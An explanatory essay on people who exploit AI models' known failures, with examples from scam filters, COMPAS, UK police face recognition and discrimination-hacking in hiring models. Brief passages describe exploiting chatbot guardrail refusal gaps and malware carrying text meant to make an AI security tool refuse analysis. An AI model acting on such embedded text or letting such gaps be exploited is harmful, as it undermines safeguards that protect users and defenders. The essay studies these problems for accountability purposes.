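# Misuse that exploits an AI model's known failures

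## What does it mean to misuse a model's failures?

People misuse an AI model's failures when they learn where the model goes wrong and exploit its errors, for example to discriminate, evade a check or harm a third party. The models range from chatbots to systems that do one job, such as matching faces, scoring job applicants or detecting scam messages. Most writing on AI misuse instead covers models that do a harmful job well.

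Misuse can exploit a model's abilities or its failures, as two kinds of fraud show. In the first, the fraudster has a language model write convincing messages, or uses a video generator to imitate a colleague. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a video call on which scammers had used AI to impersonate several co-workers. A better model makes this kind of fraud more effective. In the second, the fraudster writes the message by hand, but the victim's mail filter runs on a model, and the fraudster has noticed that it reliably lets through a certain kind of message it should stop. This fraud depends on the filter's failure, so a better filter would end it.

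The filter's weakness is a known failure, meaning an error pattern that someone has documented or noticed and can therefore predict. A failure can be known even if only the fraudster has noticed it.

### Ten messages and a threshold

Suppose a room-rental website uses a model to filter out scam messages. The model scores each message from 0 to 100 for how much it resembles a scam, and the site blocks every message that scores above a set threshold. Ten messages arrive. Four are scams, with scores of 95, 88, 72 and 40. The other six are honest. Three are from people writing in their first language and score 10, 15 and 25. Three are from people writing in a second language and score 35, 65 and 78, perhaps because the scams in the training data had similar grammar mistakes.

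With the threshold at 60, the site blocks three scams and two honest messages. The two honest ones are false positives, or false alarms. The scam that scored 40 gets through, which makes it a false negative, or miss. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | Scams missed (of 4) | Honest first-language messages blocked (of 3) | Honest second-language messages blocked (of 3) |
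|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 80 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

No threshold classifies all ten messages correctly, because one scam scores lower than two of the honest messages. Whoever sets the threshold chooses which errors the filter makes and, in this case, whom they affect. At 60, the filter blocks a third of honest messages overall, but it blocks two in three for one group and none for the other, a gap called an error disparity.

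A well-known real example is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in 2016. The software mistakenly labelled black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, and mistakenly labelled white defendants low-risk twice as often as black defendants.

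Chatbots have a similar problem. A guardrail is a safeguard that makes an AI system decline harmful requests, and developers either train it into the model or add it as a separate filter. When a guardrail misses, the chatbot answers a request it should have refused, while a false alarm causes over-refusal, in which the chatbot declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Hoffmann explains that developers struggle to eliminate both errors because the model lacks the context to recognise malicious intent, so a guardrail that stops it writing phishing emails will probably stop it writing some ordinary emails too. A chatbot can also have a refusal gap, meaning that it refuses a harmful request in one language but grants an equally harmful one in another, or that its refusals depend on which group the request targets.

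### Where existing taxonomies draw the line

Now suppose the website's owner would rather not have foreign tenants, has seen the error figures, and leaves the threshold at 60 because of them. Nobody has broken into anything or tampered with a message, and the filter is doing the job it was built for. The owner's conduct is therefore hard to place in the classifications that researchers use for AI harm.

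Several definitions of misuse go back to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey of the field. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes two terms from it. Malicious use is the intentional use of AI for harmful outcomes, and malicious abuse is the exploitation of AI systems themselves, for instance by manipulating, evading or poisoning them. A broad reading of "malicious use" would cover the owner, but the 2018 survey set algorithmic bias aside as an "unintentional" form of misuse and concentrated on people who set out to undermine someone's security.

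*Artificial Intelligence Crime* (Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter, 2022) sorts examples into malicious use and malicious abuse. Under malicious use it lists social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or information), misinformation, hacking and autonomous weapons. Under malicious abuse, which exploits the models' vulnerabilities, it lists integrity attacks, unintended AI outcomes, algorithmic trading and membership inference attacks, which reveal whether a given record was in a model's training data. The closest category for the rental site is "unintended AI outcomes", although the site's owner wants the outcome.

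Marchal and colleagues built on that work by classifying 191 cases of generative AI misuse reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. They separate tactics that exploit what a system can do, such as impersonation or mass-producing fake accounts, from tactics that compromise the system itself, such as corrupting its training data or stripping out its safeguards. Their definition of misuse excludes harm from malfunctions, limitations or biased outputs "without a discernible actor involved". That exclusion would not apply if the owner had a language model do the sorting, because there would be a discernible actor. The list of compromises includes altering an input to fool a model, but neither list includes leaving the system alone and profiting from its mistakes.

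Nearly nine in ten of their cases exploited capabilities, but this doesn't show that the misuse of failures is rare. The team worked from news coverage and warned that it would miss covert operations and cases with less noticeable harm. A biased filter that someone has quietly left running fits both descriptions. Most of the compromises they found were research demonstrations. Only two were real-world cases, one meant to stop developers from taking copyrighted work without permission and the other to give users an uncensored chatbot.

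Hoffmann's scheme comes closest to describing the problem. Hoffmann, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and derived six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional (systems designed for harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems) and three are unintentional (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from putting a working system in the wrong setting). Misuse means using a system for harm against its developers' intentions, but the owner is using the filter as its developers intended. Failure includes biased output, but Hoffmann describes failure as behaviour that the developer, deployer and user generally do not expect, and the owner expects the biased output every day.

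Hoffmann concedes that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule is reasonable for someone who works from press reports, but it means that a deployer who keeps quiet is classified as having caused an accident. By contrast, Hoffmann classifies "adversarial reporting" by outsiders as misuse. In this case, right-wing trolls reported posts by minority creators on TikTok in large numbers, because the platform sometimes removes a post automatically once enough users have flagged it, whether or not it breaks a rule.

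*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) classified 9,001 incidents, partly by whether the harm came from the intended use or from misuse. Its codebook counts a case as within purpose if someone used the system for what it is evidently for, "including harm from its errors, bias or design". The rental filter is within purpose under this rule, whatever its owner was thinking. Another rule sorts cases by who or what drove the harm. A case belongs with malicious actors if a person deliberately used AI to hurt someone, and with misinformation or system failures if the system failed on its own. Both descriptions are true of the rental site.

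There are good reasons to separate accidents from attacks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for AI audits, does so because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns accidental harm to safety and deliberate exploitation to security. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, treat malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks as three separate categories. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, add that categories overlap and that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They consider this tolerable because different taxonomies answer different questions. A missing category is therefore acceptable in itself, but it creates a practical problem. Quality engineers look for faults and don't expect an adversary,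 while security staff look for intruders, so neither group looks for someone like the owner of the rental site.

One existing definition does cover this case. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) pooled 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and defined a risk as intentional if it arises as an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal". Once the owner has read the figures, the blocked messages are an expected outcome and so count as intentional. Slattery and colleagues coded 21% of the risks as "other", either because the source didn't clearly blame the human or the AI, or because the risk came from the two together. They note that the earlier frameworks rarely theorised such interactions.

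### A test for what counts

A case counts as misuse of a failure if the failure is predictable and the actor knows of it and gains from it.

A failure is predictable if someone knows roughly how often it will happen. The owner can't tell whether the next honest message from a second-language writer will disappear, but knows that most will and can plan on that. A bizarre chatbot answer that never recurs may do serious harm, but nobody can plan to exploit it.

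People can learn of a model's failure from a published audit, the deployer's logs or trial and error. Proving that they knew is harder. Marchal and colleagues had to infer people's goals from press coverage and called the result an educated guess. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening on openness and AI safety, adds that a user's intent may change over time. An organisation can buy a tool in good faith, learn a year later that it is biased and find that the bias serves its interests. The case becomes misuse around the time someone sees the evidence of bias and decides not to act on it, even though the software and its outputs have not changed.

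Misuse can usually be told apart from ordinary use by whether the actor gains from the model's failures. Every organisation that keeps an imperfect system running gains something from it, but not necessarily from its errors. A hospital may screen X-rays with a model that misses a known share of tumours, but it benefits from the tumours the model finds. A useful test is whether the actor would lose anything if someone repaired the fault overnight, free of charge. The hospital would be delighted. The second fraudster would be out of business, and the owner of the rental site would need another way to turn people away. By the same test, an honest sender who works out what the filter blocks and asks a friend to tidy the grammar is not misusing it, because the sender is trying to avoid the error and a repair would save the trouble.

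Some cases are hard to classify. Police forces that keep using face recognition they know to be biased get quick leads from it, but it is debatable whether they also benefit from its mistakes.

### Three degrees of intent

Misuse is clearest when the user wants the model to make the error. The owner of the rental site wants the false alarms and would turn down a more accurate filter. The owner can also blame the software whenever anyone complains, so this is also a case of masking, which means hiding a wish to discriminate behind the output of a model known to be biased.

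Knowingly accepting the error is less deliberate and probably happens more easily. Suppose an insurer's fraud detector wrongly holds up honest claims. The company didn't buy it for that purpose, but its managers know about the errors and keep putting off a repair that would mean paying more claims. All three conditions hold, even though no one at the company wished the claimants harm.

An organisation may also neglect to find out about a model's failures. Hoffmann describes an algorithm in Arkansas that set the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Despite repeated complaints, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the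 software. Nothing in that account shows that anyone knew about the error before then, so the case does not meet the second condition. It should not count as misuse, because otherwise every careless organisation would be a misuser.

However, ignorance of a model's failures can be convenient. In another of Hoffmann's cases, a testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat an English test on someone else's behalf, and over three years the system flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers then declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas as a result. Hoffmann attributes this to people's tendency to trust a machine's output, which is probably right. Still, anyone who had looked at the total would have seen that something was wrong. An organisation that benefits from an error and declines to investigate despite such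 an obvious warning, or so many complaints, has in effect accepted the error.

### Three positions

The actor's relation to the model also matters. The actor may be the deployer, which is the organisation that runs the model on other people, the person being judged, whose message, face or application the model scores, or an outsider, who is neither. Allmendinger and colleagues similarly record whether a deployer, a user or a third party committed a misuse, but "user" is an awkward term here for someone like a defendant with a COMPAS score, who never used the system.

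People in different positions benefit from different errors. Deployers such as the rental site and the insurer profit from false positives, because each false positive lets them turn away someone they would rather not serve or pay. They also have the logs, so they are usually the first who could discover the errors.

People whose input is judged by a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) normally want it to miss, and shaping the input to cause a miss is called evasion. For example, a scammer who learns why one message scored only 40 will write the next one the same way. Evasion is easiest against a brittle classifier, whose verdict flips after small changes that don't alter the input's meaning or function. Sometimes a false alarm works just as well. Some malware, for instance, contains text meant to make an AI security tool refuse to examine it. Chatbot users are in the same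 position, because a guardrail judges every request they make. If they find a refusal gap, where the guardrail refuses one version of a request but not another, they know which version is likely to get through.

Outsiders want a false positive against someone else. The trolls on TikTok didn't run the moderation system, and their own posts weren't under review. They only needed to know that enough reports could get a post removed. According to Hoffmann, an appeal didn't fully undo the damage, because penalties grow with the number of times users have flagged a creator, even if reviewers find that the video broke no rule. Hoffmann says these penalties can go as far as deletion of the account.

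## What happens when police keep using face recognition they know is biased?

In September 2024, UK police chiefs learned that the face recognition software in their national database was biased. They ordered a stricter setting, but a month later, after police forces complained, they went back to a more lenient one. The case shows in unusual detail how an organisation comes to tolerate a known failure, because a public laboratory measured the error rates and journalists saw the police's own papers.

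### How a retrospective search works

The Police National Database pools intelligence from police forces across the UK and includes about 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people taken at police stations after their arrest. In a retrospective search, police start with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media, and the software compares it with the custody images. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to *Summary* (2025), in which the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, explains and defends the system.

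The software gives each custody image a score for how closely it resembles the suspect's picture, then lists the images with the highest scores. If the police have set a threshold, images that score below it are left out, so the list can be empty. A trained operator looks through the list. If the operator thinks one of the faces is the suspect's, an investigating officer checks the match again and considers the other evidence.

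A false positive in this system harms a stranger whose custody image resembles the suspect's picture and who may come under investigation for someone else's crime.

### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test the software in the winter of 2023. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers version 5.5 of a program by the company Cognitec, the version the police database uses.

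The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the Police Cadets. Some imitated custody images, while others were selfies or snapshots taken with a smartphone or an ordinary camera. The test database held about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men, so every group had about the same number of possible lookalikes.

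In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a custody-style picture of the volunteer, so the laboratory could count how often the software found the right person. In another 3,914, the laboratory left that picture out, so any face that scored above the threshold was a mistake. The false positive rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one wrong face.

With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. However, software without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the suspect isn't in the database. The laboratory therefore measured both kinds of search at five thresholds:

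| Threshold | Right person returned | False positives, all subjects | White subjects | Asian subjects | Black subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

### How one threshold produces unequal error rates

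When a suspect isn't in the database, the software still scores their picture against all 180,000 images. Most of the people in those images look nothing like the suspect and score low. The search is a false positive if the highest score is above the threshold, regardless of the other scores. A group's false positive rate is therefore the share of these searches for its members in which the closest stranger scores above the threshold.

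The closest stranger tends to score higher for some groups, so the same threshold allows more false matches for them. At the 0.70 setting, this stranger clears the threshold in about 12% of searches for white subjects and 51% of searches for Black subjects. A common explanation for such gaps is that developers trained the software on too few faces from some groups, but the laboratory did not measure the cause. To give white subjects the same risk of a false match that Black subjects face at 0.80, the police would have to lower the threshold to somewhere between 0.75 and 0.70.

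The most widely quoted rates hold at a threshold of 0.80. Suppose the police run 1,000 searches for each group at that setting, and none of the suspects are in the database. The expected number of false alarms is:

- White subjects: 1,000 × 0.0004 = 0.4
- Asian subjects: 1,000 × 0.040 = 40
- Black subjects: 1,000 × 0.055 = 55

False alarms occurred in one of every 2,500 searches for white subjects and one of every 18 for Black subjects. Most of the errors for Black subjects involved women, whose false alarm rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. If police ran 1,000 searches for 800 white, 100 Asian and 100 Black suspects, they could expect about ten false alarms. On average, fewer than one would come from the 800 searches for white suspects.

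The hundredfold gap between white and Asian subjects is a rough estimate, because the standard error of the rate for white subjects, a measure of its uncertainty, is as large as the rate itself. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be quite different.

These rates also don't apply directly to police work. The real database is about a hundred times larger, so false positives should be more common at the same threshold because more strangers could score above it. Most false matches come from the same group as the suspect, and a database of people whom police have detained presumably contains far more white men than the balanced test set did. That would raise the false positive rate for white men in particular and narrow the ratio between groups.

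The laboratory estimated how the demographic mix of suspects affects the result. It reweighted its searches to match national arrest figures and recorded who ranked first when the right person was absent. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of these wrongly listed people but only about 1% of arrests. Asian men made up 27%, against 7% of arrests, while white men made up 29%, against 69% of arrests. This estimate still relies on the balanced test database, but it shows that groups with few arrests can make up a disproportionate share of the wrong matches even when most suspects are white.

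At the strict threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives but missed more of the people it should have found. It also performed unevenly across groups, returning the right person in 98% of searches for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects. These misses may leave a victim's case unsolved, but they don't put an innocent person under suspicion.

### The stricter setting lasted a month

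Signs of bias appeared before the laboratory's test. The database has offered face recognition for more than a decade, and the Home Office upgraded the algorithm in 2021. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that Home Office tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before. The same tests found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

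In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the order the next month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads; the share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias, but said it had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

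At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have cut the number that returned a potential match from 14,000 to 3,500. Whether this was a serious loss depends on how many of the other 10,500 searches had found the right person. In the laboratory's tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 in every 100 true matches, which suggests that a stricter setting should keep most of them. But the volunteers' photographs were generally sharp and well framed. A blurred CCTV image can lower the score of a true match, and the laboratory warned that police might need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. The two settings the police tried may also have been different from 0.80 and 0.90.

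The forces' complaint may therefore have been partly justified. The fall from 56% to 14% can't show how justified it was, because both figures include wrong matches as well as right ones. To judge the stricter setting, the police would have needed to know how many potential matches led to the right person before and after the change.

The Home Office published the laboratory's results on 4 December 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs had learned of the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said it was disappointing not to have been told sooner, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The Association of Police and Crime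 Commissioners (APCC, 2025), whose members oversee local police forces, complained that people had known of the failures for some time without telling the communities affected. The APCC knew of no individual who had come to harm, but attributed this to "luck" rather than "design".

Keeping these error rates secret did little to protect anyone, because no outsider could have used them to change the police's threshold. In other cases, publishing a weakness can help attackers.

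### The official defence

The Home Office and the police responded that, at the setting the police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. They said it is more likely to wrongly list people from some groups only in "a limited set of circumstances", and that it makes no decisions. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine any potential match, treat it as intelligence rather than evidence, and look for corroboration before they act. The Home Office stressed that these safeguards were in place before the laboratory's test.

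It also said that the police had since reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments. The Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm that could run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and it had asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used the technology. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database as of November 2025.

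The 99% figure is probably accurate, but it doesn't address the complaint about bias because it covers only searches in which the right person is in the database. False positive rates are measured on searches for people who aren't in it. In the laboratory's test, the most lenient threshold had the highest rate of finding the right person, at 99.8%, but it also returned a wrong face in a third of the searches for people who weren't in the database.

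Human review is a better defence, because a false positive is only a name on a list and a careful operator can reject it. But the software selects the faces that most resemble the suspect's, so the operator has the difficult task of telling apart people who may look very much alike.

The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the safeguards didn't always work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, quotes the report's main findings. Some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Some acted on potential matches without making enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the software that they took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which made reliable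 matches less likely. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Forces had also kept custody images they should have deleted, so some people may have been at risk of a false match only because their images were still on file.

The Home Office had said that users must always seek corroboration, and it relied on that rule to protect people from a bias it acknowledged. The inspectors found that officers sometimes broke the rule. These findings concern some investigators and a small number of cases, so they don't show that human review usually fails.

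Poor records also make the absence of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports the inspectorate's finding that police didn't always log their use of the system. Without a record, a person who becomes a suspect may never learn that a face match was the reason. In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the Home Secretary about allegations that face recognition errors had led to wrongful arrests of men from minority ethnic groups (*Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026). One of these arrests came after the laboratory's results were public. The committee asked how the Home Office was counting such cases.

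### Which algorithm and threshold are in use?

The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using, but the published figures narrow it down. The Home Office said the success rate at the police's setting was over 99%. In the laboratory's test, the rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 but 97.4% at 0.85. If the Home Office took its figure from that test, the police were using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in 2025. The false positive rates in the worked example would then be the lowest that the laboratory measured at any threshold in that range.

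Police forces still appear to have been using a lenient threshold in the year to 31 March 2026. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 retrospective searches that year, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 14% under the strict threshold of 2024. The forces may have submitted better pictures since then or counted matches differently, but they are unlikely to have gone back to the strict threshold.

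The old algorithm also seems to have remained in general use into 2026. In February, the policing minister told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that forces would pilot the new one, and the committee concluded from this that police outside the pilot were still using the old one. The inspectorate's finding of continuing bias in November is consistent with that conclusion, but doesn't establish how many forces, if any, had switched by then.

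The replacement comes from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it on the same volunteers. The Home Office said the results would inform the settings of a new national matching service. Those settings matter as much as the software. The minister had said only that the new algorithm "can be used" without significant bias, so the committee asked whether police might also use it at settings where the bias was significant. If that is allowed, a force that wants more leads could press for a lower threshold again, as forces did in 2024.

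Upgrading the old software might have reduced the bias sooner. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec had reached version 5.9 while the police were still using 5.5. Cognitec says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias, but its own claim is weaker evidence than an independent test.

### Was this misuse?

By September 2024, the police knew about the error disparity and could predict whom it would affect. They lowered the threshold to get more leads. Nothing in the documents that Wilding and Boffey describe suggests that anyone wanted more false matches of Black or Asian people. The police knowingly accepted the bias, but that does not prove they wanted to discriminate, which masking would require.

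It is less clear whether the police gained from the errors themselves. They would presumably welcome a free repair that removed the false matches and kept the true ones, and the Home Office has already paid for an attempted repair. A wrong match also wastes officers' time, as Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, pointed out to the journalists. But the forces judged the system by the number of leads it produced, so a false match counted in its favour until somebody ruled it out. The case is therefore on the border of misuse, closer to the insurer that postpones a repair than to the landlord who wants the filter to be wrong.

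### Similar problems elsewhere

Police in the American city of Jacksonville also relied too heavily on face matches. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) attributes wrongful arrests there to officers who treated the software's suggested matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of investigating further. This is the danger the British inspectors warned about. It is a failure of police procedure and doesn't by itself show that officers knowingly accepted a bias.

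Newer software also has unequal error rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition algorithms from many developers. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps between groups persist in the latest results even as the leading algorithms change. These are one-to-one tests, in which software decides whether two pictures show the same person, as at a passport gate. They don't directly measure how often a search of a large database returns the wrong person.

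According to a Federation of American Scientists figure cited by CaraComp, the best-performing system as of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These groups are at the extremes, and most comparisons would give a smaller ratio, but a police force can't assume that a highly ranked algorithm works equally well for everyone. It has to test the software at the threshold it intends to use.

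### What the equality duty requires

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires British public bodies, including police forces, to have due regard to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It governs how a body reaches a decision and doesn't dictate the outcome.

A police force that knows its software is biased must therefore find out whom the bias affects and how badly, and take this seriously before deciding to keep using it. It should consider ways to reduce the harm and reassess when new evidence appears. It can't leave this work to the supplier. The force may still conclude that the software's value to investigations justifies its use. But under a separate rule in the same Act, if a practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, the force must be able to show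 that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The courts have already applied the equality duty to face recognition. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that two researchers who observed the Metropolitan Police's early trials thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. In the 2020 Bridges case, the Court of Appeal ruled that another force, South Wales Police, had breached the duty because it hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether its live face recognition software was biased. The force had argued that officers checked every match, but the court didn't accept this as a substitute for investigating the software, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

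Unlike South Wales Police, which had failed to ask whether its face recognition was biased, the chiefs' council knew about the bias and changed the threshold anyway. The council did weigh the bias to some extent, since its documents set the reduction in bias against the loss of leads. Whether this amounted to due regard would depend on what else it considered, including whether it looked at an intermediate threshold. On the laboratory's images, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost fewer than 2% of true matches and removed more than 90% of false positives. The results might be less favourable on real police images, but the police could have tested that. Fussey told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny.

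Regulators have since pressed for better controls. The ICO audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, which the forces accepted in full or in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The recommendations covered data protection more broadly, but the ICO's advice included checking that systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias. The inspectorate found that the law hadn't kept up with the technology and that no comprehensive statute governed its use. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before these findings, the government promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology.

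## How can an organisation benefit from a model's errors and hide its intent?

The British police chiefs who lowered their face recognition threshold recorded what they knew about the bias and why they accepted it. An organisation that wants its model to make errors has good reason not to keep such records. It can hide its intent by choosing a biased model from several that look equally good, or by publishing only the tests that the model passes. If it profits from errors whoever they affect, it may have little need to hide anything, because most people never contest the decisions.

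### Masking

The idea of masking comes from Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), a study of how American employment law handles data mining. Data mining software looks for patterns in past records, such as what an employer's best workers had in common, and uses them to judge new cases. The employer has to decide what counts as a good worker, which records the software learns from and which facts about applicants it considers. Any of these decisions can disadvantage a group by accident, and an outsider who sees only the finished model may be unable to tell whether a prejudiced employer made them on purpose.

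Suppose earlier managers gave women unfairly low ratings, and an employer who knows this trains a model on those ratings. As Barocas (2019) explains in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, such a model seems to perform well on standard tests because the tests use the same biased ratings as the correct answers. If the managers rated a capable woman poorly and the model rejects her, the test counts the rejection as correct. The employer can then cite the high accuracy as proof that the model is objective.

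An employer who wants to exclude a group can also use software to infer people's sex or ethnicity from other data instead of asking. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* attributes the prejudice in such cases to the people who decide to make the inference and act on it, not to data mining itself. Inspecting the software may therefore reveal little about anyone's intent.

Barocas and Selbst thought discrimination by algorithms was almost always unintentional. They may be right, although successful masking looks like an accident and so would be hard to count. Masking also takes less effort when the failure is already known, because the employer can keep a bias that the developer left in the model by mistake instead of building one in.

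### Equally accurate models can fail different people

When developers train a model several times, changing only the random starting point or the sample of training data, they often get versions that are equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. The versions mostly give the same results in clear cases but can differ in close ones, because the training data support more than one way of deciding them.

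Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and half of each group are qualified. The employer has trained two screening models, an even one and a lopsided one:

| | Even model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men wrongly rejected (of 250) | 25 | 5 |
| Qualified women wrongly rejected (of 250) | 25 | 45 |
| Unqualified men wrongly accepted (of 250) | 25 | 45 |
| Unqualified women wrongly accepted (of 250) | 25 | 5 |
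| Total errors (of 1,000) | 100 | 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Men accepted (of 500) | 250 | 290 |
| Women accepted (of 500) | 250 | 210 |

Both models are 90% accurate for men and 90% accurate for women. But the lopsided model rejects 18% of qualified women and only 2% of qualified men. It accepts 42% of all women and 58% of all men, so women's acceptance rate is 72% of men's. American employment regulators have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, suggests a selection method may be discriminatory.

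An employer that prefers men can study this breakdown, choose the lopsided model and then describe the choice as neutral. It may be able to say truthfully that the model was as accurate as any it had, is equally accurate for both sexes and does not use the applicant's sex as an input. The best evidence of intent is that the employer also had the even model and rejected it, but the employer can delete that model.

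Multiplicity can also help the people a model harms. If a fairer model is just as accurate, the company can't say that accuracy required the bias. Some researchers therefore argue that firms should search for "less discriminatory algorithms", meaning models that perform equally well overall but put legally protected groups at less of a disadvantage. Sceptics object that the search might never end, since another round of training could always produce a fairer model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a procedure for showing that a firm has searched enough. Roughly, the procedure treats each newly trained model as a random draw and estimates how much the firm could still gain by drawing again. A company that had followed it would have trouble claiming that it never found the fairer model.

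### Choosing the test that the model passes

A company can also keep its biased model and look for a test that makes it seem fair. Suppose a biased model has a 5% chance of passing a fairness test because the sample happens to contain people it treats well. If the company runs the test on 20 independent samples, the chance that the model passes at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company can then publish that result and leave out the failures. In practice, it would probably divide the same data in different ways, so the samples would overlap and the chance would be lower, though still higher than with a single test.

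Emily Black and co-authors named this problem discrimination-hacking in 2024, after p-hacking, in which scientists try many analyses and report the one that gives a statistically significant result. Discrimination-hacking can involve choosing among models as well as among samples. If a company trains a hundred models and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups, that gap may be small by chance and may widen when the company uses the model on new applicants. This can happen to a company that wants a fairer model, so a misleading report doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead.

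*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes a related trick, which is choosing what to measure. A company can keep one measure of fairness but change the groups it compares, for example by reporting results for women and for ethnic minorities but not for women from ethnic minorities. It can also keep the same groups and change the measure, as the employer with the lopsided model could do by reporting that accuracy is equal for men and women without mentioning that qualified women face nine times the risk of rejection. The paper demonstrates both methods on real datasets.

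Changing the measure works because fairness has several reasonable definitions that often conflict. ProPublica criticised COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, for its unequal error rates. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Both can be correct, because an imperfect model generally can't satisfy both definitions when the groups have different recorded rates of reoffending. A dishonest company can exploit this, since a model that fails one definition may well pass another. *Fairness Hacking* doesn't accuse ProPublica or Northpointe of doing so. Even an honest analyst has to choose a measure, but hiding the measures that gave bad results is deceptive.

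### Explaining away an unfair model

Companies may have to explain their decisions to a regulator, a court or a rejected applicant. Many models are too complicated to explain directly, so developers often build a second, simpler model that imitates the first and present the simpler model's rules as the explanation. They measure its fidelity, the share of decisions on which the two models agree.

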